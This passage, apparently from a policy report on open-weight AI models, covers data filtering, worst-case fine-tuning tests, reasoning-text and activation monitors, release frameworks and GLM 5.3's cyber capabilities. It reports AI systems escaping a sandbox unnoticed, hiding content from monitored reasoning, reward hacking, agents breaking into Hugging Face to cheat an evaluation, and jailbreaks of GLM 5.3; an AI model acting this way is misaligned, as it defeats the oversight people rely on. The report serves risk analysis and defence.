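Researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise and harder to undo. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens instead of discarding whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with up to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to do anything dangerous. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing power. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many training tokens as undoing RMU. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and it refused them more reliably than an unfiltered one.

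In *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), filtering is combined with active suppression. Most training steps make the model better at predicting ordinary text, but after every 50 of them Glarou and Jaggi add one that makes it worse at predicting medical text. They then counted the tokens of medical papers, in millions, that each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model:

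| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Suppression made the largest model 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone did, and the advantage grew with model size. It did slightly more damage than filtering to the model's ability in biology, a neighbouring subject. The barrier is still low in absolute terms, since two million tokens is about as much text as 20 novels and roughly 0.01% of the model's training data. These numbers can't be compared directly with O'Brien's 305 million, because predicting the wording of medical papers is a different test from answering exam questions.

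Another approach is to train a model so that knowledge of a sensitive subject collects in a separate group of weights. The developer can delete those weights before publication and could keep the complete version for approved users. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used models of up to 5 billion weights. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the study also found that filtering has a larger effect on larger models.

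The 6.9-billion-weight models from 2025 are still the largest in these experiments, and Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. The trend with size is encouraging, but larger models learn more from each example. A frontier model might therefore learn more than a small one from a few dangerous documents that slip through a filter.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not train such a model from scratch. The researchers removed the model's refusals, then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. They compared these versions with OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight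 models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The biology version scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point above it on the fourth. On tests run with SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the DeepSeek model. On most of OpenAI's biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss. The hacking version never beat o3, and no model completed any simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI says an internal safety group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices real help in creating a known threat.

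Wallace and colleagues didn't give the competing open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk. The result was good evidence for OpenAI's decision to publish in August 2025, but it quickly became outdated. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found Kimi K3.1 Pro about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which is far better than o3. Wallace and colleagues foresaw that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each added little.

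The test also involved a weak form of filtering. OpenAI had reused a filter for dangerous material from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. After halving, a fact that appeared in a thousand documents would still appear in about five hundred, leaving the model many chances to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove every relevant document. The two OpenAI models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the cut, but it shows no benefit from halving the data.

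### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents and that a model can't easily work out from the rest. Specialised biology fits this description fairly well. A model can explain a discharge letter without knowing how to alter a virus, though a filter that removes too much could make the model worse at explaining infections.

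Filtering training data seems to work poorly on general tendencies, such as a willingness to insult people or comply with harmful requests. A model doesn't need rare facts to be abusive. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen it. They suspect that a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

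Hacking is a harder case for filtering because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. Someone who repairs a software flaw has to understand how an attacker could use it, and much of that understanding comes from ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues count this as an open question. In the gpt-oss test, most of the hacking version's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. This suggests that filtering may work less well than hoped, since a model that gets better at long tasks of any kind will probably get better at hacking.

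Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. This lowered the model's score on exploiting software flaws by less than ten percentage points, leaving most of the ability in place.

### Marks that trace copies

Other tools help trace where a model came from after it has spread. They could help a site such as Hugging Face recognise a renamed copy of a model it has removed, or help investigators work out which model a criminal used, but they don't prevent misuse.

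A hosting company can watermark text by slightly favouring certain tokens as the model writes, but anyone running a downloaded copy can use software that skips this step. Developers can also build a mark into the weights, either as an unusual response to a particular input or as a faint pattern in the numbers. Casper and colleagues report that marks meant to identify a model's output can become undetectable after common changes such as fine-tuning, merging two models or storing the weights in fewer bits.

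Researchers can also compare two models' weights to judge whether one descends from the other. This needs no mark and takes little compute for a single pair, but checking every pair among 10,000 models would require about 50 million comparisons. The method also works badly for distilled models, which may share none of their teacher's weights.

A developer might one day publish a cryptographic proof of how it trained a model, for example that it left out a particular set of documents. Outsiders could then check the developer's claims about filtering without seeing the data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of weights still takes far too much computing power.

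### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models:

| Stage | Open problems |
|---|---|
| Choosing training data | Learning which harms filtering prevents; filtering many languages, images and very large datasets; predicting when harmless data will produce dangerous abilities |
| Training | Unlearning that survives tampering; planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping models from using harmful information they look up |
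| Evaluation | Agreeing on standard tampering tests; deciding which changes a worst-case test should include; finding the strongest attacks and defences without trying every combination; testing thousands of models |
| Staged release | Protecting the withheld part of a model that runs partly on the user's computer; making that arrangement fast and cheap; finding out whether special hardware or encryption can control access |
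| Tracing | Marks that survive modification; tracing descent across whole collections of models; affordable proofs of how a developer trained a model |

Some of these safeguards have worked poorly so far. O'Brien and colleagues tried to plant false beliefs in models by adding documents with incorrect biology to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology questions.

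Developers also publish little about what they do. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's report described tests of what the model could do after hostile fine-tuning. None mentioned training to resist tampering, staged release or ways of tracing copies. Some developers may have used these methods without reporting them, but a hospital choosing between the ten families could not have found out which models would keep their safeguards after fine-tuning.

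## How organisations supervise models they run themselves

A model can explain a prescription wrongly even with all its safeguards intact. When a hospital runs the model itself, no provider is monitoring the output, so the hospital's own staff have to catch the mistake.

Operator oversight comes down to what a responsible person can do while the system is running. The EU AI Act gives a legal version for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the person in charge must be able to:

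- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, to suspend a system that appears dangerous, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. A tool that explains discharge letters may not count as high-risk, but these duties are a sensible test for any system.

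Much of this supervision does not depend on having the model's weights. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants them to name a reviewer, define that person's authority and the events that trigger intervention, provide a route for raising problems, and record what happened. In the hospital, the reviewer could be a pharmacist who reads a sample of explanations every morning and can switch off the tool without asking anyone, whether the model is open or closed. Having the weights mostly helps staff notice faults and find their causes.

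### The same tasks with a closed and an open-weight model

| Task | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on the hospital's machines |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the version | The hospital can request a dated version until the provider retires it | The files stay the same until the hospital changes them |
| Keeping full logs | The hospital can save requests and replies, but not the provider's internal records | The hospital can save everything, including internal activity |
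| Reading the reasoning text | Often only a summary | The full text |
| Monitoring internal activity | Only the provider can do it | The hospital can do it if it has the staff |
| Repairing a fault | The hospital can change its own instructions, then has to wait for the provider | The hospital can also fine-tune or replace the model |
| Shutting down | The hospital stops sending requests | The hospital switches off the server |

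Full logs matter most when someone challenges a decision. A ministry that has to explain why its system flagged a benefit claim can run the claim again on the same weights and examine the model's internal activity. But a ministry that runs its own model also controls more of the logs, so it has to keep more of them and protect more personal data.

Shutting down differs least between open-weight and closed models, because cutting the connection to a closed model is as quick as switching off the server that runs an open-weight one. Shutting down either kind is harder if it runs an agent that rebooks appointments, because stopping halfway could leave patients with their old appointment cancelled and no new one. The hospital needs a way to withdraw the agent's passwords and finish its work by hand.

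Many organisations use open-weight models through a host. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to various models, the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Organisations that use a host get few of the advantages in the right-hand column, and they usually can't attach a monitor to the model.

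### How far to trust the reasoning text

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can reveal why it took an action, so operators commonly have a second AI model read both the reasoning and the actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommended investing in this monitoring, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

Reading a model's written reasoning becomes less useful if the model can do hard tasks without writing anything down, or can keep selected things out of the text. UK AISI measured both abilities in tests it reported in December 2026. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about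 six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces these abilities to how developers build models. Models that predict text better after initial training also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can give it more control over what it writes, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes from them that monitoring through reasoning text will get harder as models improve.

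Open-weight models trail the best closed models by some months, so their reasoning text may be more dependable for now. That advantage would shrink as they catch up. Developers that distil stronger models might lose the advantage sooner, because they train on another model's text.

In another AISI test, models tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. ifeng reports that AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and that the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

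A hospital that receives only a summary of the reasoning is closer to this position than one that sees the full text. Even the full text doesn't guarantee effective monitoring, though. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

### Monitors that read internal activity

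A probe, a small detector that reads a model's activations, gives an operator evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. It takes little extra compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed and needs no second language model to read the text.

Reflection AI built a probe to catch people using its model Beam for hacking. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained it on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' work. At every token, the probe combines Beam's activations at one layer with a running memory of the conversation and produces a harm score. If the score passes a threshold, the operator can block the reply or steer Beam towards a safe one. The probe has about 350,000 weights, compared with Beam's 501 billion.

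Alfano and colleagues compared it with Kimi K3 reading the text. They set both monitors to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a calibration set:

| Monitor | Harmful passages caught | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless coding sessions flagged in a separate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Beam's activations | 93.1% | 94.1% | 0.56% |
| Kimi K3 reading the text | 72.7% | 92.6% | 0.03% |

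The probe's 20-point lead on passages almost disappeared on whole conversations. Its main strength is finding where the harm is, which matters to an operator who wants to block one step and let the rest of the work continue. Under a stricter limit of 1% false alarms, the probe also led on whole conversations, by 80% to 65%. The comparison favours the probe somewhat, because it had specialised training and Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

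The probe reduced Beam's output only slightly. With 64 people using Beam at once, output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared Beam's chips and by 0.6% when it had its own chip. Alfano and colleagues also replayed successful attacks on Beam, and those that went unnoticed fell from 8.27% of all attempts to 0.56%. The attackers had not known about the probe, so they could not adapt to it.

Closed providers can use probes too, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's. Customers benefit from these probes but can't choose what they detect, whereas an operator with access to activations can. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect personal information handled by Rakuten's AI agents. They did about as well as using a second language model for the task, at much lower cost. A hospital could use similar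 probes to find letters in which a model has included another patient's details. Goodfire sells this kind of technology, so independent tests would be welcome.

### Setting an alarm

A probe can separate good cases from bad ones quite well on average and still be useless as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe on an agent built from a small Qwen model. The agent read documents containing hidden malicious instructions, and the probe predicted whether it would carry them out. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the instructions at least once in ten attempts. Thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms on these cases gave 19% to 20%.

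The 38 cases were just short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had set in advance. Monitors that combined activations with text did better in two other settings, catching 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% threshold. The result is a reason to be wary of a good average score, but it does not prove that probes fail.

The hospital could set its own threshold by scoring letters it knows to be harmless and using the highest score. Let α be the share of false alarms it will tolerate and δ the risk it accepts that the true share is higher. It then needs *n* independent, typical letters, where

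(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

With both at 5%, *n* is 59. Reducing α to 1% raises *n* to 299. A hospital with thousands of letters can easily supply that many, but the calculation doesn't show how many dangerous letters the alarm will catch. Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high, because someone would have to read 500 of the ten thousand letters sent overnight.

False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because the monitor checks them repeatedly. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks sets off at least one alarm 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An operator should therefore measure false alarms per task.

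Most of these results also concern misuse by people. A probe for the model's own misconduct has to detect other behaviour, such as reward hacking, in which a model cheats to earn credit for a task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies this cheating and that probes can detect it. Alfano and colleagues have not tested whether their probe works on a model that tries to evade it.

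Operators can also ruin a monitor by training the model against it. If the hospital fine-tuned its model to stop setting off alarms, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving as before. Alfano and colleagues cite earlier research which found that reasoning text can become less informative under this kind of training. They leave open whether probes would still work after it.

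### What the operator has to supply

A hospital that switches from a closed provider to a model it runs itself loses the provider's filters and investigators. Some developers publish a separate filter model alongside their weights. Criminals can switch this filter off, but the hospital has good reason to keep it on. The hospital still needs someone to install the filter, update it and handle the requests it blocks.

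Internal monitors require scarcer skills. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, describes free software that attaches probes to a running model. It comes without trained probes, so the hospital would have to make or obtain its own. The paper also shows how easily a do-it-yourself version could go wrong:

- A busy server processes many requests together and reshuffles them at every step. Unless the software keeps track, it could attribute one patient's activations to another patient's letter.
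- With Llama-type models on the popular vLLM server, the obvious place to read activations gives the wrong numbers.
- The software relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it supports only a narrow range of versions. By default it refuses to run on a model split among several workers, a common arrangement for very large models.
- If a probe takes too long, the operator has to choose between letting the reply through unchecked and cutting it off. On vLLM, waiting for the probe delays every other request in the same batch.

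Recording a model's activations at full scale is demanding even for specialists. Goodfire had to modify the software that runs Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, to record its activations. Developers in the SlashData survey also reported operational problems.

The theoretical advantage of open weights is therefore much more useful to a ministry with its own AI engineers than to a hospital with two overworked IT staff. The hospital may get better supervision from a closed provider, or from a contractor that runs an open-weight model for it and shares the logs.

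### When harmless fine-tuning weakens a model

Fine-tuning lets the hospital correct a fault that a provider might ignore, but Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This is probably because fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals, while ordinary letters contain nothing that would teach the model to keep refusing. Tse and colleagues also cite an attack in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

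A model trained on wrong answers in one narrow subject can start to behave unethically in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. OpenAI studied it in 2025 and found it in several subjects, and also in models without safety training. OpenAI also found patterns in GPT-4o's activations that became stronger when the model was misaligned in this way, so a probe that detects these patterns might give an operator early warning.

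When OpenAI mixed correct answers with wrong ones, broad misalignment appeared only once a substantial share of the answers were wrong. A few errors among thousands of discharge letters might therefore not cause it, but they are still a good reason to have a clinician check the letters first.

These problems also affect closed models. GPT-4o is closed, and Casper and colleagues note that several studies of harmful fine-tuning used services sold by closed providers. But an operator with its own copy has to do all the checking itself. The hospital can keep the original weights, test both versions on the same dangerous and ordinary requests, and go back to the original if the new one refuses less. It should also retest its probes, since each was trained on one particular model's activations.

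Downloading a version that somebody else has fine-tuned is riskier. Open-weight models often pass through several people, and Casper and colleagues point out that any of those people could add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor. An organisation without the staff to look for a backdoor should get its weights from the original developer.

### AI systems that act against their operators

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. Tse and colleagues leave this risk out of their November 2026 framework because, they say, there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes it worse. They promise to add it if some appears. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion.

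It is a fair statement about the evidence, but that evidence would be hard to collect because developers can't see what happens to downloaded copies. A hospital whose agent disobeyed instructions, for example, might never tell the developer. The framework also lists misaligned models among the possible sources of harm and argues that open weights widen every category on that list. That is hard to reconcile with leaving out loss of control.

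An organisation that keeps a model's weights private can withdraw the model when it finds a fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to create new tests. If the weights had been public, the company could only have warned people. Other copies would have kept running with the same fault, many of them in organisations with weaker monitoring than OpenAI's.

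Defenders of open release can reply that closed labs run the strongest systems and some of the most alarming ones. The hundreds of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were, according to Goodfire, trying to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The company had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and put a larger training run on hold. Keeping the weights private did not prevent these problems, but it did let OpenAI pause training.

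This is a good reason to watch closed labs first, but it doesn't settle what happens when open-weight models reach the same level, which has recently taken two to six months from a closed model's release. If the closed lab has published what went wrong, open-weight developers can use that time to test for the same fault. Otherwise, they may release a model with that fault and be unable to take it back. Nobody has shown that open release makes loss of control more likely, but it plausibly makes a dangerous system harder to stop, and a framework for irreversible decisions ought to cover that.

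A model's size provides some protection for now. A runaway copy of Kimi K3 would need a server full of specialised chips, and there are far fewer such servers than laptops to find and switch off. This protection will shrink as smaller models become more capable.

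## Deciding which models to publish

A developer can't take back published weights, so it has to judge the danger before it releases them. Asking whether a model could help someone do harm doesn't settle much, because textbooks, search engines and older models can too. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the useful question is how much harm the release would add. They call this marginal risk:

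marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

### One model, three answers

Suppose 1,000 criminals try to break into hospital networks each year. With ordinary hacking tools 2% of them succeed, and with a new model 5% would. The marginal risk of publishing that model depends on what the criminals can already use:

| What criminals can already use | Break-ins without the release | Break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
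|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| An equally capable closed model, whose provider stops half of them | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| An equally capable open-weight model | 50 | 50 | 0 |

In the second row, the 500 criminals who get past the provider cause 25 break-ins, and the 500 who go back to ordinary tools cause 10.

The answer also depends on what other developers are about to publish. If one of them is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, the release in the first row adds seven or eight break-ins rather than 30. Developers can rarely be certain of this, though, and each can use the others as an excuse to publish.

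Marginal risk can be negative. If publication also let hospitals find and fix their own flaws, so that only 1.5% of attacks succeeded, the first row would end with 15 break-ins, five fewer than before.

Real estimates are much harder to make. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to describe the threat and the existing risk and defences, then show how much risk the model adds, how easily people could defend against it, and what assumptions they made. Most of the misuse studies they reviewed left some of this out. Two years later, Tse and colleagues find that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

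### Small additions that accumulate

The main objection to marginal risk is that many small additions can make a large one. Imagine that developers will accept any release that adds no more than five break-ins a year, and that each of ten successive releases adds three. Every release passes, but break-ins rise from 20 to 50. If *H*₀ is the harm at the start and *H*₁₀ the harm after the tenth release, the separate marginal risks add up to the whole increase:

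(*H*₁ − *H*₀) + (*H*₂ − *H*₁) + … + (*H*₁₀ − *H*₉) = *H*₁₀ − *H*₀

Supporters of marginal risk can reply that the developer of the tenth model controls only its own release. If it keeps its weights private, it prevents three break-ins, and the other 27 happen anyway. Defences may also improve between releases, which would keep the total below 30.

This reply works well for a developer that makes one decision. It works less well for a company that published four of the ten models and compared each with its own previous one, and it doesn't help a government, which is responsible for the total. Both could keep a second, fixed baseline, such as the harm expected from the tools of January 2025, and limit the increase since then. Tse and colleagues more loosely recommend that developers periodically review whether the build-up of capabilities should change the threshold for release, but they set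 no schedule or limit.

People who favour a stricter approach also place the burden of proof differently. Under a marginal-risk test, developers can usually publish a model if no added harm has been demonstrated. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would let them publish an advanced model only when there is credible evidence that people can manage its risks. It points out that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far isn't evidence of safety, because capabilities are changing quickly.

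The two approaches lead to opposite decisions when there is little evidence, which is most of the time. Özcan and colleagues' rule suits a decision that nobody can reverse. But developers may be unable to produce the required evidence for any very capable model, since safeguards in published weights are so easy to remove. Hospitals, researchers and small countries would then lose the strongest open-weight models because of harms that might never have happened. Özcan and colleagues try to limit this loss with tiers, so that a model too risky to release to everyone could still go to some people under conditions.

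### Four factors and three zones

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI published in November 2026 turns these ideas into a procedure for developers. Tse and colleagues ask a developer to consider four things:

- **Deployment environment:** where and how people will run the model, under which laws, and who can supervise it.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model itself.
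- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do that makes a particular harm possible.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together outpace the fourth. A model that is good at breaking into networks might be acceptable to release if most hospitals patched their software within days, but not if they took months. The framework has no formula for this and relies on an overall judgement.

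Publishing a model makes the first two factors worse. The model will run in places unknown to the developer. Everyone gets it at once, from people who can only copy a published trick to organisations with as much money and skill as the developer. Beginners also benefit when professional teams publish versions without refusals. For this reason, Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and to set a lower limit on dangerous capabilities than for a closed model.

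The developer then puts the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for versions that someone has maliciously modified | Publishes the weights, with documentation and a way for people to report problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Restricts access or widens it in stages, for example to approved researchers or through an API |
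| Red | Unacceptable | Suspends the release until a new assessment |

A model that outperforms the best closed models needs the most thorough testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below them needs only simplified tests. Developers should retest a model whenever they materially change its training data, its training method or the tools it can use, since the old assessment may no longer apply.

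The yellow zone is awkward because its measures depend on the developer controlling access, and they stop working when it publishes the weights. A staged release can gain time, reveal faults and let other people prepare, but if nothing has changed by the end, the model is as dangerous as before. A developer that moves from the yellow zone to publication should be able to say what changed.

The framework also leaves the developer to assess its own model. Outside auditors may take part, but no outsider can overrule the company, which may be losing customers to a rival while it waits.

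### The staged release of GLM 5.3

Tse and colleagues use Z.AI's GLM 5.3 as their example of a staged release. When Z.AI introduced the model on 14 August 2026, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.AI would give selected partners access first, widen access later, and release the weights in about two weeks, after security assessments and work on the safeguards. Z.AI would also reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions of its own service for verified users. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

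Z.AI delayed releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 because the model had become better at hacking than the company expected. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes how Z.AI deliberately trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. But the largest gains came in exploiting those flaws. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the new model has the same base as GLM 5.2 and that every improvement came from later training. This is a good reason to retest models after such training, even when the base hasn't changed.

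The company's own scores give a rough idea of what the release added:

| Test | GLM 5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym (attack tasks completed in six hours, out of 869) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 |

GLM 5.3 added little ability to find flaws, because another open-weight model, an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, already scored 83.3%. But it was far better at developing attacks than Kimi K3, then the obvious open-weight alternative. Mythos 5 was better still, but Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations, so most criminals could not use it. Most of the marginal risk was therefore in the second and third rows.

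Z.AI had screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training still applies when someone downloads the weights and runs the model themselves, and it seems to have achieved little. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM 5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano's team works for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but researchers at Epoch AI also met no refusals when they used the model to develop attacks, work they described as a security exercise.

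The licence also restricts little. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a company needs a security review only if its annual revenue exceeds $10 billion and it wants to sell access to the model, which applies only to the largest cloud companies. Hardware is also less of an obstacle than with Kimi K3. Cornelißen gives a minimum of 217 GB of memory, less than a single Nvidia B300 chip has. Hugging Face has counted about 410,000 downloads in a month.

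Z.AI has a serious case for publishing anyway. It argues that small security teams and the volunteers who maintain open-source software need these tools as much as the large companies that Anthropic and OpenAI approve. It says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, and it offers to scan open-source projects. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company used GLM 5.2 to investigate because guardrails had stopped American models from helping. A calculation of marginal risk should include this benefit. But GLM 5.2 was already public, so the case supports publishing capable models in general more than publishing GLM 5.3.

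*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.AI's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register before using the models most capable of hacking. Under the framework's table, Z.AI should have published only if it judged the risk broadly acceptable even for maliciously modified versions. Z.AI admitted in August that it could not control how people would change or use the model. The delay improved on Chinese developers' usual practice and gave partners two weeks to look for problems, but there is no public sign that it made the published model much safer.

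Outside governments could not have corrected the decision either. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its assessment of GLM 5.3 on 17 September, 20 days after the weights were released. For GLM 5.2, it finished 22 days after the release. Three weeks is quick for a government laboratory, but CAISI had to start from a model that was already public.

### Attacks built from public repairs

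When volunteers repair a flaw in open-source software, they usually publish the code change before the update reaches users. During this interval, called the patch gap, an attacker can work out the flaw from the repair. This used to take scarce expertise. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM 5.3 could do it alone.

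The model produced working attacks against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Users could have lost private files just by visiting a malicious page. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

The figure of $1,000 leaves out the preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early trials and a realistic test environment cut off from the internet. A criminal might need less, or might copy someone who had already paid for it. Six successes out of six also leave room for failure. If each attempt had succeeded independently with probability *p*, six in a row would still happen 5% of the time when

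*p*⁶ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 61%. And the attempts weren't fully independent, because the attacks on the latest versions also relied on a separate flaw that nobody had published. Epoch AI reported it, and Mozilla repaired it on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder.

Similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the team spent about as much on them. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

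Claude Mythos Preview had this skill before GLM 5.3 did. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had it work from 18 Firefox repairs, and it built eight working attacks. Anthropic could decide who used that model. Releasing GLM 5.3 made the same kind of skill available without a provider who could refuse access, and a marginal-risk calculation should count the harm this added. The calculation changed again when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Removing GLM 5.3 from every website today would probably prevent very little harm, which is how the cumulative problem arises.

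### Whether defenders have enough time

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models, 4 to 7 months on its July tests, as time for defenders to prepare. In April, Anthropic tried to use that time by giving Mythos Preview only to trusted security teams. According to Fasano and colleagues, those teams found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open-weight model had similar skills, about five months later.

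Those months help defenders, but not equally. The selected teams could start looking for flaws in April. The hospital's IT staff had no access to the model and could benefit only when a supplier repaired its software and they installed the update. A flaw found in May but not repaired at the hospital until October was still open when GLM 5.3 came out. When the lag ends, attacks are also cheaper as well as easier to obtain. One attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM 5.2.

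The lag gives no protection against flaws that people discover from now on, because attackers already have a capable model. The risk then depends on how many days pass between publishing a repair and installing it. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week. If a developer publishes a repair the day after one update, users wait six days for the next. An attacker who needs between 12 hours and two days to build a working attack can use it for the remaining four to five and a half days. If the hospital tests each update for a week before installing it, it is exposed for another week.

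Software developers can act on this without any decision on open weights. Ament and colleagues advise them to keep security repairs private until the update is ready, to move repairs from test versions to the main version faster, and to avoid publishing several repairs together if an attacker could combine them. Open-source projects that keep repairs private would lose the public review their members normally give each other's changes. Private repairs may not stay safe either, since AI is getting better at reconstructing code from a finished program. Anthropic showed this with Mythos Preview on Windows, whose source code isn't public.

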